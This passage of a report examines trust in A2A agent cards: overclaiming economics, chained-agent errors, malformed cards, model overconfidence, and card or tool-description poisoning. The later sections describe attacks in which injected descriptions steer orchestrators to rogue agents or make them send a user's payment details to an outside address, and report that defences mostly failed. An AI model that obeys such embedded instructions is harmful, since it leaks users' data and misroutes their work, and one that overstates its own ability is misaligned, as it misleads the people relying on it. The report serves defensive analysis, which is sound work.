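|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87 | 0.55 | obtain it |
| Weak, extra cost of faking 0.20 | 0.92 − 0.25 = 0.67 | 0.55 | fake it |
| Weak, extra cost of faking 0.40 | 0.92 − 0.45 = 0.47 | 0.55 | go without |

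At an extra cost of 0.20, weak providers obtain the credential too, and callers soon learn that it is weak evidence of quality. At 0.40, only good providers hold it. Providers then have a reason to invest in quality again, as long as becoming good costs no more than 0.37 − 0.05 = 0.32.

A high enough *c* makes an honest market possible but doesn't guarantee one. The model has other equilibria in which nobody obtains the credential because callers would think no better of a provider that had it. Mittal rules these out with a standard refinement from game theory, in which callers infer that only a good provider could profit from taking the test. Human buyers may well reason this way, but it is an open question whether language models do when they compare cards.

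Mittal proposes raising *c* with costly signals, tests and reputation, which the paper calls a trust layer above A2A and MCP. The simulation is a few hundred lines of Python in which providers repeatedly choose whether to invest and what to advertise. Each provider picks whatever would have earned it the most in the current market. The results are averages over 24 random starts. Without any checks, reliability fell to 0.55 within a few rounds and almost no providers invested. With *c* set at one and a half times *g*, reliability stayed near 0.92 even though only 58% of providers invested, because callers sent their work to the ones they could recognise as good. When Mittal varied *c*, the market switched from widespread overclaiming to almost none as *c* passed *g*.

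The simulation results add little to the proofs. They mainly confirm that the equations behave as derived when many providers adjust at once. Mittal set every provider's reliability by hand, gave the program error-free information about which answers were correct, and queried no language model. Mittal writes that the sizes of the effects are not empirical evidence about real systems.

### Errors along a chain of agents

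One agent's unreliability matters more when it passes work to others. In Mittal's example, a planning agent asks agent A to extract the obligations from a contract. A delegates the summary of clauses to B, and B asks C to resolve the cross-references. If each is right 85% of the time, their failures are independent and the final answer needs all three to be right, the chance of a correct answer is

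0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61

A manager who would accept an agent that is right 85% of the time might reject a system that gets nearly two in five contracts wrong. The table repeats the calculation for other values, including those of Mittal's good and weak providers.

| Reliability of each agent | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 92% | 78% | 66% |
| 0.85 | 85% | 61% | 44% |
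| 0.55 | 55% | 17% | 5% |

This arithmetic holds even if all three agents' cards are honest. If the cards included honest figures, an orchestrator could multiply them to estimate the result before delegating, but at present it has no figures to use. It also may not know how many agents are in the chain. Because the A2A Protocol keeps agents opaque to one another, Norvik could pass the German contract to two subcontractors while the planning agent sees only Norvik's card.

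The 61% figure assumes that the agents fail independently, which is unrealistic, as Mittal acknowledges, because many agents share training data and tend to fail on the same inputs. This overlap can make the chain more accurate. If all three agents failed on exactly the same contracts, the final answer would be right 85% of the time. In the worst case, where they always failed on different contracts, it would be right 55% of the time.

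Shared errors make a majority vote less reliable when an orchestrator asks several agents the same question. If three independent agents are each right 85% of the time, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. Agents with the same blind spots will often agree on the same wrong answer, and their agreement makes that answer look more certain.

A check after each step helps more. If it catches and corrects half of an agent's errors, the agent's effective reliability rises from 0.85 to 0.925, and a chain of three is right 79% of the time. This only works if somebody can recognise an error. Mittal gives the example of a fluent summary that confuses which party to a contract must compensate the other. The program doesn't crash, time out or return a malformed file, so ordinary error handling won't detect the mistake.

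### How well the argument holds up

Mittal's paper is a single-author preprint, and Mittal calls its contribution conceptual rather than experimental. The proofs are short and seem to follow from their assumptions. It is much less clear that real markets for agents meet those assumptions or are heading for collapse.

The weakest premise is probably that callers have no memory. Mittal describes a network in which agents meet repeatedly and keep their identities, but the theorem about collapse leaves repeated dealings out. They make a large difference. In a remark near the end, Mittal estimates the future income that an overclaimer stands to lose as roughly

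δ / (1 − δ) × *p* × *g*

Here *p* is the chance that callers catch the overclaimer in any one period, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that the provider gives to the next period's income relative to this period's. The loss exceeds the gain, *g*, when *p* is greater than (1 − δ)/δ. For a company that plans to stay in business and has a δ of 0.99, a detection rate of just over 1% is enough. With a δ of 0.9, the rate must exceed about 11%. With a δ of 0.5, the loss would only equal the gain even if detection were certain.

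So a modest amount of memory can keep an established translation company honest, provided that customers sometimes notice bad work. It does little to deter a publisher that expects to be gone next month or can return under another name, which is easy when a registry accepts any valid card. The manufacturer would also have trouble noticing a bad translation, because its own agent handles legal German poorly, which is why it needs a translator. A customer who orders a computer program and can run tests on it is much better able to notice bad work.

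Enforceable contracts weaken the model in a similar way. A refund clause makes overclaiming more expensive, as does a court that takes false advertising seriously. Akerlof's article discussed guarantees, brand names and licences as institutions that counteract the lemons problem. Mittal is right that agent protocols contain none of these, but companies that trade through the protocols can still use them. These protections are less useful for small jobs, because nobody will sue over a thirty-cent translation. The caller also may not know which legal entity to sue, since the `provider` field is optional.

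Evidence from real agents also contradicts the strict form of the theorem. If free text carried no information about quality, ranking agents by their descriptions would do no better than chance, but GPT-5.2 clearly beat chance in the test by Wu and colleagues. One likely reason is that descriptions also cover what an agent is for, which most publishers have no motive to lie about. A translation agent, for example, gains little from claiming to plan driving routes. Mittal's model covers only providers that advertise the same skill, where the incentive to exaggerate is strongest. Another reason may be that many publishers are honest even when lying would benefit them. Wu and colleagues' results can't distinguish between these explanations.

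Mittal also argues that confident mistakes are "the common case, not a corner case", citing three benchmarks from 2022 and 2023. These are old for this field, and they measure how often language models err or differ from one another. None compares an agent's work with its card, so it is hard to measure how far the decline Mittal describes has gone, or to say whether it has started. The argument is better as an account of incentives. It describes a market where callers can't judge the work, won't return and have no contract, so a card gives good providers no way to earn more than weak ones.

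### False privacy codes on websites

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) is a well-documented precedent for unchecked machine-readable claims. The World Wide Web Consortium published this standard in 2002 to let websites describe their privacy practices in a form that browsers could act on. Its short version, the compact policy, was a string of three- and four-character codes about cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. For example, `NID` meant the site kept no information that could identify the visitor, and `TEL` meant it might use the information for telemarketing. The standard obliged any website that used the codes to "make these statements in good faith".

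Versions 6 to 8 of Microsoft's Internet Explorer used these codes to filter cookies. By default, the browser rejected cookies from third parties, such as advertising networks, if they came without a compact policy or with one that disclosed certain uses of personal data. This could stop parts of a website from working. However, the browser looked only for combinations of codes that Microsoft considered unsatisfactory. It ignored invalid codes and didn't check whether compulsory ones were missing, so a third party could get its cookies accepted by sending a meaningless string.

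In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) used a program to check compact policies from 33,139 websites for invalid codes, missing codes and contradictions. They found errors in 11,176 of the policies, or 34%. Counting by domain lowers the figure to 24%, because large hosts repeated the same mistakes across many sites. At its default setting, Internet Explorer did not block cookies for 98% of the faulty policies. Neither Amazon's entire policy, `AMZN`, nor Facebook's from the year before, `HONK`, was a valid code.

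Many administrators had copied their codes from advice on how to stop the browser blocking cookies. Microsoft's support site recommended an invalid string of three codes as a workaround for a problem with framed pages, and Leon and colleagues found it 2,756 times. A blog post from the publisher O'Reilly recommended a different string, which appeared 4,360 times. This string had no formal errors, so it isn't counted in the 34%. The researchers examined 30 of the websites that used it. They found no readable privacy policy at 15, and none of the policies at the other 15 properly matched the codes.

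The error rate includes typing mistakes and misses false statements that are correctly formatted, so it doesn't measure how often administrators lied. Leon and colleagues conclude that most errors came from administrators who wanted to get past the filter and didn't think about accuracy. In Mittal's terms, *g* was a working website and *c* was close to zero.

In December 2001, before the P3P standard was final, somebody proposed adding a code that in effect meant "just kidding" to a policy that would pass the filter. Cranor (2001), who later co-wrote the study, replied on a public mailing list that this clearly violated the specification and that many people expected the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to view it as deceptive. Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that P3P policies were legally binding. But by the time of the 2010 study, the FTC had not acted against any deceptive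 machine-readable policy, so the legal risk did little to raise *c*. Outside certification didn't help much either. Of 391 websites that had both a compact policy and a seal from TRUSTe, a privacy certification company, 134 had errors in their codes, and Leon and colleagues suspect that TRUSTe didn't review them.

Agent cards resemble compact policies in that the publisher writes the claim, software acts on it without a person reading it, and a favourable claim brings an immediate benefit. But visitors to a website couldn't observe what happened to their data, whereas the caller of a translation agent receives a translation that someone could examine. P3P also didn't fail completely. About 27% of the websites without detected errors published the full privacy policy that the standard required, compared with 10% of those with errors, which suggests that some publishers took the rules seriously.

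Agent cards are in one way harder to police than P3P policies. P3P's codes had fixed meanings, so a program could find contradictions between them, but a program has no comparable way to test an agent card's claim of "legal terms suited to the target jurisdiction". Leon and colleagues thought that Internet Explorer could have reduced the errors in P3P policies by rejecting malformed ones, but they warned that publishers might then have made more of the errors that a program can't easily detect.

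## How do vague fields, old versions and honest errors mislead?

A card can mislead an orchestrator even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose Norvik shortens its skill entry to "Translates legal documents", and an invented competitor, Clearterms, uses the same three words. Norvik means that it translates German contracts into English, while Clearterms means that it rewrites legal English in plain English for people who have to sign something they don't understand.

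The planning agent searches for "translate legal document" in an index that holds these two cards and QuickTongue's. The search program ignores word endings and uses the weighting formula from Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues. "Translate" appears in all three cards and has a weight of 1.00, while "legal" and "document" each appear in two and have a weight of 1.29.

| Card | What the publisher means | Text score | What the manager would receive |
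|---|---|---|---|
| Norvik | German contracts into English, clause by clause | 3.58 | a full translation |
| Clearterms | legal English into plain English | 3.58 | a readable summary |
| QuickTongue | any text, forty-two languages | 1.00 | a general translation |

Embeddings wouldn't break the tie, because identical texts produce identical lists of numbers. The language model that makes the final choice might be influenced by the word "Translator" in Norvik's name. Without such a clue, the choice could depend on something unrelated to the job, such as the order of the cards in the prompt.

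If Clearterms gets the contract, it may refuse. But its underlying model can probably read German, so it may well return a fluent English version in which "gross negligence" has become "serious carelessness", and mark the task "completed". Mittal calls this a misroute, meaning that a task reaches an agent whose advertised skill doesn't match the need. A sample request on each card ("Translate this supply agreement into English", "Explain this lease in simple words") would prevent this, but cards don't have to include one.

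### Words without shared definitions

Registries also set their own rules for agent cards. KubeMQ's *Agent Cards*, the documentation for one registry, tells publishers that callers find agents by filtering on tags. But it treats tags and descriptions as optional, while A2A requires both, so an agent can register without tags and never appear in a search by tag.

Google's registry indexes skill text for keyword search and limits each card to 10 KB, according to Google Cloud's *JSON schemas*. Sirenic, a seller of European company data, lists 116 skills on its public card. Under Google's limit, it would have fewer than 90 characters for each skill's name, description and tags, so it would have to drop skills or describe them in a few words.

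Some cards are vague because nobody at the company wrote them. Lane (2026), in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, found that most companies in a series of reviews had a card that came from the platform hosting their documentation and listed one generic skill. Such a card describes the documentation service accurately, but an orchestrator trying to do business with the company could mistake it for the card of the company's own agent.

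A dishonest publisher can exploit the same vagueness. "Handles legal documents in any language" would match requests for contracts, court rulings and birth certificates, and it is harder for a customer to disprove than an open boast such as "the most accurate legal translator". If the customer complains about a bad contract translation, the publisher can reply that "handles" didn't mean "translates".

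### A yes without a scope

Even with a shared vocabulary, callers would learn from a skill entry only that an agent offers the skill. Mittal describes this as a single bit of information, whereas the agent's true reliability can change with features of the input, such as its length or subject.

Suppose Norvik translates 95% of contracts under ten pages correctly and 60% of longer ones, and four in five of its customers send short contracts. Its overall rate is

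0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88

Norvik could in good faith put "88% accurate" in its description even though the manufacturer's forty-page agreement would have only a 60% chance of being translated correctly. An accuracy figure is therefore of limited use unless the card also states which inputs it covers. Norvik could also test only short contracts and truthfully advertise 95%. The standard fields don't require it to disclose how long the contracts were.

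### Missing and malformed fields

Publishers often get structured fields wrong, even though these should be less ambiguous than prose. APIs.io, a catalogue of the interfaces through which programs call online services, has graded published cards since the summer of 2026. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) describes the first round. APIs.io requested a card from each of the 22,341 web hosts in its catalogue, at both the current path and the older one, and 20,185 answered. It found cards from 65 providers. Ten passed every structural check, 14 had minor faults and 41 failed a check that APIs.io considered essential.

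The survey has since grown to 421 providers, according to a September 2026 copy of its results page, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*. Of these, 258 (61%) pass, 124 fail an essential check, and 36 serve their card at the old path, where a client built for version 1.0 won't look.

An article on the same site, *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026), sorts the 226 cards the survey had found by 16 September into 160 that conform, ten that nearly conform and 56 that fail. Of the failures, 53 lack `protocolVersion`. Nineteen cards give `capabilities` as a list instead of an object with named fields, and fourteen have a `skills` field that isn't a list. That week, APIs.io opened a registry that rejects any card that fails one of these three checks and reports which check failed, so the publisher can fix the card and resubmit it.

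A mistake in a card's structure can lead different clients to opposite conclusions. Suppose a card has `"capabilities": ["streaming"]`, which is a list where an object is expected. A strict client rejects the card. A lenient one looks for a field called `streaming`, finds none and treats the agent as unable to stream. Another lenient client searches the list for the word and requests a stream.

Sample code can spread such mistakes. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0 Alpha1*, a guide to a pre-release software kit, builds an example card whose skill has no tags. It gives the input format as `text` instead of the standard label `text/plain`, which the final version calls for. An orchestrator that filters for that exact label would discard an agent whose card copied the example, even though the agent can read plain text.

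Contradictions in prose are harder to resolve than those between structured fields. A skill entry can override the card's default file formats, so a program can use the skill's value when the two differ. There is no comparable rule for a card whose description reads "contracts of any length" but whose skill entry mentions "short agreements". One model may follow the broader wording and another the narrower.

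Lane attributes the malformed cards to a lack of feedback, because publishers got no response when they posted a card and often had no tool to check it. The 41 publishers whose cards failed in July included Cloudflare, Pinecone and other well-known technology companies. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) adds that the ten publishers whose cards passed scored lower than those 41 on the general quality of their interfaces, perhaps because the better companies had adopted cards early and never updated them. An AI system generated that report from Lane's data, so it deserves less weight, but carelessness seems a poor explanation for errors by so many competent companies.

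Because honest errors are common, a malicious publisher can also plausibly claim that a faulty card is a mistake. Suppose ten out of every 1,000 publishers are malicious, all ten leave an essential fault in their cards, and honest publishers do so at the September rate of 29%. A check would flag about 297 cards, of which about 287, or 97%, would come from honest publishers.

### Cards for two versions of the protocol

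Some of the confusion comes from the change from version 0.3 to version 1.0, which moved or renamed several fields. The main differences, as Clix sets them out in its developer documentation, are these:

| Information | Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Address | `url`, with further ones in `additionalInterfaces` | inside each entry of `supportedInterfaces` |
| Protocol version | one `protocolVersion` for the whole card | inside each entry of `supportedInterfaces` |
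| Login requirements | `security` | `securityRequirements` |
| Longer card for logged-in callers | `supportsAuthenticatedExtendedCard` | `extendedAgentCard`, inside `capabilities` |

*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a guide on Google's developer forum, tested how well the versions work together. It paired two clients, one for each version, with three servers: an old one, a new one and a new one in compatibility mode. Five of the six pairs worked. The old client failed with the plain new server because it fetched the card, didn't find `url` at the top level and stopped with an error before it could send a message. Compatibility mode fixes this, but it is off by default, so a company that upgrades its server can lose customers who still use old clients without noticing.

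The test used a minimal agent with no login requirements, and real cards can cause other problems. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* found that a new client could use an old server, but *The A2A CLI turns any script into an agent* (2026) reports that the A2A project's new command-line client, built for version 1.0, rejected APIs.io's own card. The card declared version 0.3 and had a single login scheme with two OAuth flows (two ways of obtaining an access token), while the new client required exactly one flow per scheme. The APIs.io catalogue had been counting this card in its own site's favour.

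The same confusion affects the survey's grades. Its results page lists `supportedInterfaces` as an error and gives `additionalInterfaces` as the required field. That was true of version 0.3, but the survey's stated standard is version 1.0, in which `supportedInterfaces` is correct and required. The check for `protocolVersion` may have a similar fault. If it looks only at the top level, it would reject Norvik's card, which has the field inside its interface entry, and some of the 53 rejected cards may be correct too. Ten of the first fourteen cards on the survey's conformant list declare version 0.3.

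The results are therefore better evidence of disorder than of an exact error rate. Cards with `capabilities` as a list, or with no proper list of skills, are wrong under either version. But the rise in the pass rate from 15% in July to 71% in mid-September doesn't show that publishers improved at that pace. *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* reports that 52 of the 226 grades had been wrong until that week, 46 of them too harsh, because whoever graded the cards had applied rules that weren't in the published criteria, including one that penalised `supportedInterfaces`.

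Publishers can't expect the old format to disappear soon. Ghumare notes that the official JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 only on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification froze. Google Cloud's documentation still describes both formats, with a shortened 1.0 card for one product and the full older layout for another.

Compatibility mode could also be used to deceive. It produces a card with fields for both old and new clients, and a publisher who edits the card by hand could give them different addresses. Old clients would then send contracts to one server and new clients to another. An attacker could do this deliberately, so that a reviewer with a current client tests a well-behaved server while older clients reach a different one. The attack is hypothetical, but the attacker could convincingly call it a mistake, because an honest publisher might also forget to update a line after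 an upgrade.

### One name for two agents

Suppose the manufacturer has recorded that an agent named "Norvik Contract Translator" got 190 of 200 translations correct. If another agent has the same name, which A2A allows, a program that looks up records by name will credit the second agent with the first one's work. This can happen by accident, without anybody copying Norvik's card.

Recording the web address helps, but agents that share a server may differ only in the routing code, `tenant`, on their cards. Ghumare points out that the specification defines no format for this code, so the manufacturer would have to store it exactly as Norvik gives it. The term "agent card" is also ambiguous, because Tsoi (2026), in the Internet-Draft *AgentCard*, proposes a separate format with that name, which covers prices as well.

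Under Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), two companies called Norvik would have different identifiers, because their domains differ. *I added Agentic Resource Discovery to 0xinsider* (2026), a developer's account of adopting ARD, gives the identifier pattern as `urn:air:<publisher>:<namespace>:<name>`. A registry can check that the publisher part matches the identity in the publisher's own file.

Even with unique identifiers, an orchestrator may not see the publisher's own description. 0xinsider, a site that tracks bets on the prediction market Polymarket, published nine ARD entries. On 23 September 2026, its developer searched for the site by name on ora.ai, a registry, and found only entries that ora.ai had written under ora.ai's domain. An orchestrator that relied on those entries would get ora.ai's interpretation of what the site offered.

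### The same card after a change of model

A record can also belong to the right agent but be out of date, because Norvik can replace the agent's model without changing its card, for instance when a cheaper model comes out. Mittal uses the term "drift" for the resulting change in the agent's true reliability.

Suppose the old model earned the record of 190 correct translations out of 200, or 95%, and the new model gets 75% right. After fifty more contracts, the manufacturer can expect about 37.5 further correct translations. The combined record would be

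(190 + 37.5) / (200 + 50) = 0.91

A rate of 91% looks like a slight decline, although one in four new translations is now wrong. The larger the old record, the longer it hides the change. If the manufacturer knew the date of the switch, it could start a new count, but A2A doesn't oblige Norvik to announce it. agentpeering's *State of A2A registry* makes the same complaint about changes to skills, which a publisher can make without any notice in the card. (agentpeering sells its own trust score as a remedy, so it has a reason to stress the gap.)

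Frequent checks of the card catch only some changes. APIs.io fetches registered cards every night, which would reveal a new description or address by the next day, but not a new model behind an unchanged card. Other platforms may miss changes to the card itself. Google's Gemini Enterprise copies the card when a company registers an agent, and *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* warns that the company must update this copy itself after an upgrade. If it doesn't, the planning agent could be reading an outdated card for an agent whose model has since changed.

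Drift needn't be harmful, since a new model may be better. But a dishonest publisher can easily exploit it by earning a good record with an expensive model and then switching to a cheap one. Companies often change models for ordinary reasons, so a customer who notices a decline in quality will find it hard to tell whether the publisher planned it.

### When agents estimate their own ability

In the cases so far, the publisher knew more about the agent than its card revealed. A publisher may also believe a wrong claim, especially one that comes from the agent. A company could ask its agent to draft the card, or to estimate how often it succeeds at each skill. Researchers have tested such estimates by asking language models to predict whether they will complete a task, then comparing the predictions with the results. None of the four studies below used agent cards.

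Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model tested was overconfident about its chances of completing tasks. Most models' predictions still separated successes from failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although Claude models did improve. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. When shown examples of their own earlier failures, some models lowered their estimates and made better decisions about which tasks to accept, but others didn't.

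Being able to tell easy tasks from hard ones would help if the planning agent could ask Norvik's translator about this particular contract. It helps much less on a card, because the publisher writes the card before seeing the contract. The overall level of the estimate matters most on a card, and the models did badly on that.

*Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and leading models on command-line tasks, measured the size of the error. Each model read only the task description and estimated its own chance of success before taking any action. The table shows how far the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate for three models, in percentage points.

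| Model | TBLITE benchmark | TB2.1 benchmark (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

Models overstate their success rates by such different amounts that an orchestrator can't reliably pick the best agent by subtracting the same amount from every claim. Suppose one translator runs on GLM-5.2 and succeeds 60% of the time, and another runs on Qwen3.5-9B and succeeds 40% of the time. With the errors from the first benchmark, their cards would list 73% and 78%, and the orchestrator would choose the worse agent. It would make this mistake whenever the GLM-5.2 agent's true lead was less than 25 points. Neither publisher would have lied, and the orchestrator couldn't correct for the difference because cards have no standard field for the underlying model.

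*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found large errors in estimates made after the work was finished. In the worst case, a Gemini model estimated its chance of success at 77% when the actual rate was 22%. Adversarial prompting, which makes the agent look for faults in the work, reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it. A publisher who runs a hundred trial tasks and lets the agent mark its own answers could therefore get a badly inflated success rate and sincerely believe it.

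Broad ratings may also hide large differences between tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) asked models to rate their skill from a description of a task and found these ratings comparatively unreliable. Performance also varied greatly between tasks based on the same dataset, and expertise in a subject didn't explain the variation. Those tasks involved estimating probabilities, so the result may not fully apply to translation. If it does, a translator that does well on supply agreements could do badly on leases, and an entry for "legal documents" would be too broad for a single success rate, even an accurately measured one.

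## How does an exaggerated card win work from better agents?

Suppose Norvik rewrites its translator's card without changing the translator. The new description is full of superlatives, gives an accuracy figure that nobody measured and claims to cover every kind of document. The translator still gets only twelve out of twenty contracts right. Lexbridge gets nineteen right, and its card still has just one dry sentence about a clause library.

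An orchestrator that chooses agents by reading their cards has nothing to check the cards against, whereas a human buyer usually compares an advertisement with something else, such as a sample or a colleague's opinion. The model judges the translator's ability by Norvik's own description of it, so Norvik can make the translator seem better by editing a sentence.

Exaggeration can help even before a model reads the card. In the earlier keyword search for a translator, QuickTongue scored 3.29 and Norvik's original card scored 6.67. If QuickTongue's publisher adds the words "supply" and "contract", the two cards tie at 5.86. Norvik's score falls because both words now appear in two of the three cards and so carry less weight. Lexbridge stays at 2.00. QuickTongue would still have to accept PDFs to pass the filter.

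### Persuasion and instruction

Once the card is on the shortlist, its text can influence the model in two ways. The first is persuasion, in which the card gives reasons to prefer the agent, such as superlatives, invented accuracy figures or a claim to handle every task. The model is still doing its task of picking the best agent, but with false or empty information.

Instruction is text that the model treats as an order, such as a demand to choose this agent over all others. This is a form of prompt injection, in which somebody places commands in material that a model is only supposed to read. It can work because the model receives the developer's instructions, the cards and the user's request as one long text, and models don't reliably separate what they should obey from what they should only consider.

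Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also treat exaggerated claims and explicit commands as separate kinds of manipulation. The difference matters for defence because an honest card has little reason to give the orchestrator commands, so a command is at least suspicious. But superlatives are common in honest advertising, and a filter that rejected them would reject many harmless cards.

### Demonstrations with agent cards

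LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a blog post from its SpiderLabs security team, describes a small test with four dummy agents. One repeated text, one reported the weather, one converted currencies and one was a rogue. The rogue's description combined both methods, a claim to do everything well and an instruction to choose it for every task. When the tester asked the orchestrator for the value of one British pound in US dollars, the model chose the rogue.

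The model's written reasoning described the currency converter as the most appropriate choice, then settled on the rogue agent for its supposed versatility and priority. It also referred to the rogue agent's description as "the instruction". Both methods therefore seem to have contributed, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect how it reached its answer.

In LevelBlue's scenario, an attacker has already taken over one weak agent on a company's list and wants to see the tasks meant for the others. The attacker could then read the data in those tasks or return slightly wrong exchange rates.

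The test shows that an orchestrator can send a task to the wrong agent even when the right one is available and clearly described, but it doesn't show how often this happens. According to the post's title, the rogue will "win" all the tasks, but the post reports only one question to an unnamed model. By the usual statistical method, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. People also seldom publish failed demonstrations. The cards had no skill entries, so the model's only information about the currency converter was its name and one short sentence.

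*Agent Card Poisoning*, published in March 2026 by the test equipment maker Keysight, describes a different kind of harm. In its simulation, a user asks an orchestrator to book a hotel and supplies a name, travel dates and payment card details. The orchestrator has already collected the available agents' cards. It gives its model the request, all the agent cards and a list of tools, including one that can send data to any web address.

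Hidden instructions in the hotel agent's description led the model to plan on sending the complete booking to an outside address before delegating the task to the hotel agent as usual. The orchestrator carried out both steps. Because the booking went ahead, the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

The card in this case did harm by being in the prompt. It didn't take work from a better agent, since a hotel agent was the right choice for a hotel booking. An orchestrator that loads every stored card for every request might therefore be exposed to a malicious card even when it picks a different agent, although Keysight's example doesn't test this.

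The attack also depended on the orchestrator having a tool that could send data anywhere. If the orchestrator could only delegate tasks to agents on its list, the model could still have written the same plan, but the software couldn't have carried out the first step. Keysight doesn't give a success rate or name the model. It sells a product that simulates this attack, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

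Cohen also argues in *One Agent to Rule Them All* that adding an outside agent's card to the delegating agent's instructions creates a backdoor, with results that include data theft and phishing. Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar (2026) studied card poisoning in a controlled testbed and, according to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, showed that manipulated cards can redirect orchestrators to addresses an attacker controls. These demonstrations leave little doubt that the attack is possible, but the best figures on how strongly wording affects a model's choice come from experiments on tool descriptions.

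### How much one sentence can change

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two tools that worked identically but edited the description of one. They took requests from an existing benchmark and counted how often a model called each tool with the right inputs.

The researchers first tested two identical tools with identical, unedited descriptions. GPT-4.1 correctly called the first one listed in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never correctly called the second. The researchers therefore ran every later test in both orders so that position would not favour either tool.

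The table shows the effect of adding a claim to be the best tool (persuasion), a request for priority (instruction), or both. The last row adds several other edits, including a longer description, a usage example and claims about popularity. In each cell, the first figure is for the edited tool and the second for the original. The two figures don't add up to 100% because a model could call both tools correctly, or neither.

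| Edit to one of two identical tools | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the best | 79.5% against 18.0% | 58.1% against 18.2% |
| Request for priority | 71.5% against 23.6% | 49.8% against 25.4% |
| Both | 78.3% against 10.5% | 66.9% against 8.5% |
| Both, plus other edits | 75.6% against 6.2% | 69.6% against 6.2% |

Persuasion worked somewhat better than instruction in both models, and combining the two worked better than either alone. With all the edits applied, the tool was used correctly more than eleven times as often as its otherwise identical competitor.

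The effect of other claims varied by model. Claiming that a tool is actively maintained gave it a lead of more than four to one with GPT-4.1 but less than two to one with Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4.1 also chose tools more often when they claimed many users, though claiming ten million worked no better than claiming 100,000. Such numbers had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

Faghih and colleagues then compared ten models. On average, the models correctly used a tool with both the claim and the request in 81.8% of cases, and the original in 7.3%. The model o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, was the most easily influenced. It used the edited tool correctly in 87.2% of cases and never used the original. Extra reasoning evidently didn't make this model harder to influence, and the reasoning in LevelBlue's test didn't help either.

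The two tools in the experiment did the same job equally well, so a model lost nothing by choosing the one with the better advertisement. Even a weak reason can decide between otherwise equal options. The experiment therefore shows that wording can break a tie, but not that it can make a model choose an inferior tool.

It also shows that, across the ten models, a tool with the full set of edits had almost no advantage over a competitor with just the claim and the request (38.3% against 36.8%). If Norvik exaggerates, Lexbridge can probably win back much of its lost work by exaggerating too, and the orchestrator is no better informed. Faghih and colleagues propose giving models information about how tools performed in the past, perhaps from other agents, but they did not test this or any other defence.

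### An attack on search and choice together

A malicious publisher may put much more work into a description than adding a sentence of praise. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolHijacker, an attack on systems that first search a large library and then let a model choose from a shortlist. In the paper's scenario, the attacker can't see the library, the users' requests, the search program or the model, so they prepare the description on a substitute system.

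The researchers used one library of 199 tools and another of 9,650. For each, they chose seven tasks and wrote 100 versions of each request. They added a malicious tool and counted how often eight models selected it from a shortlist of five. The attack figures below are for the version in which a language model writes the malicious description.

| | 199 tools | 9,650 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool chosen, no attack | 98% to 100% | 87% to 98% |
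| Malicious tool chosen, all eight models | 83% to 99.7% | 78% to 93% |
| Malicious tool chosen, GPT-4o | 96% | 85% |

Without the attack, the models in these tests nearly always found a suitable tool. Adding a single description displaced that tool most of the time, so the attack did more than break ties between equally good options.

Crude commands did much worse. Against GPT-4o, five kinds of handwritten injection succeeded in between 0.4% and 32% of cases with the smaller library, mainly because the search program seldom put them on the shortlist. LevelBlue's orchestrator read all four cards, so the rogue agent didn't have to get through a search. In a registry with thousands of agents, a card written to claim every task, with little detail about any of them, might never reach the model.

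ToolHijacker avoids this problem by writing one part of the description for the search program and another for the model. In a test on one task with GPT-4o, the part for the search program alone always got the tool onto the shortlist, but the model chose it in only 5% of cases. With both parts, the model chose it in 99% of cases.

Shi and colleagues tested five defences. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore commands in material it is only supposed to read. The attack still succeeded in 93% to 99.7% of cases against StruQ and 90% to 97% against SecAlign. The other three defences try to detect manipulated text. One checks whether the text stops a model from completing a simple known task, and it missed all fourteen malicious descriptions. The other two look for text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and together they caught one. Fourteen is a small sample, but an effective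 method should have caught more.

The researchers attribute this to descriptions that contain no obvious commands and read like ordinary accounts of what a tool does. A description can therefore steer a model very effectively without any sentence that a filter would flag as an order, which makes instruction and persuasion harder to separate in practice than in theory. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

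### Can praise beat ability?

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested newer models and included cases in which the praised tool could not do the job. Wang preregistered the main experiments, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data, and ran them on two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. In each trial, the model had to call one of two tools. The praise consisted of superlatives, claims of popularity, endorsements and promises of happy users, with no numbers or statements about what the tool could do.

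When both tools could do the job, adding all four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. A concrete technical specification helped only about as much as one superlative. In a separate exploratory test, adding invented statistics and endorsements to a description already full of praise made almost no difference.

So an overclaimer may gain little by adding an invented accuracy figure to its superlatives. The result is more discouraging for honest publishers. If models treat cards the same way, Lexbridge could pay a lawyer to measure its error rate, publish the figure, and gain no more than Norvik gains from the word "world-class".

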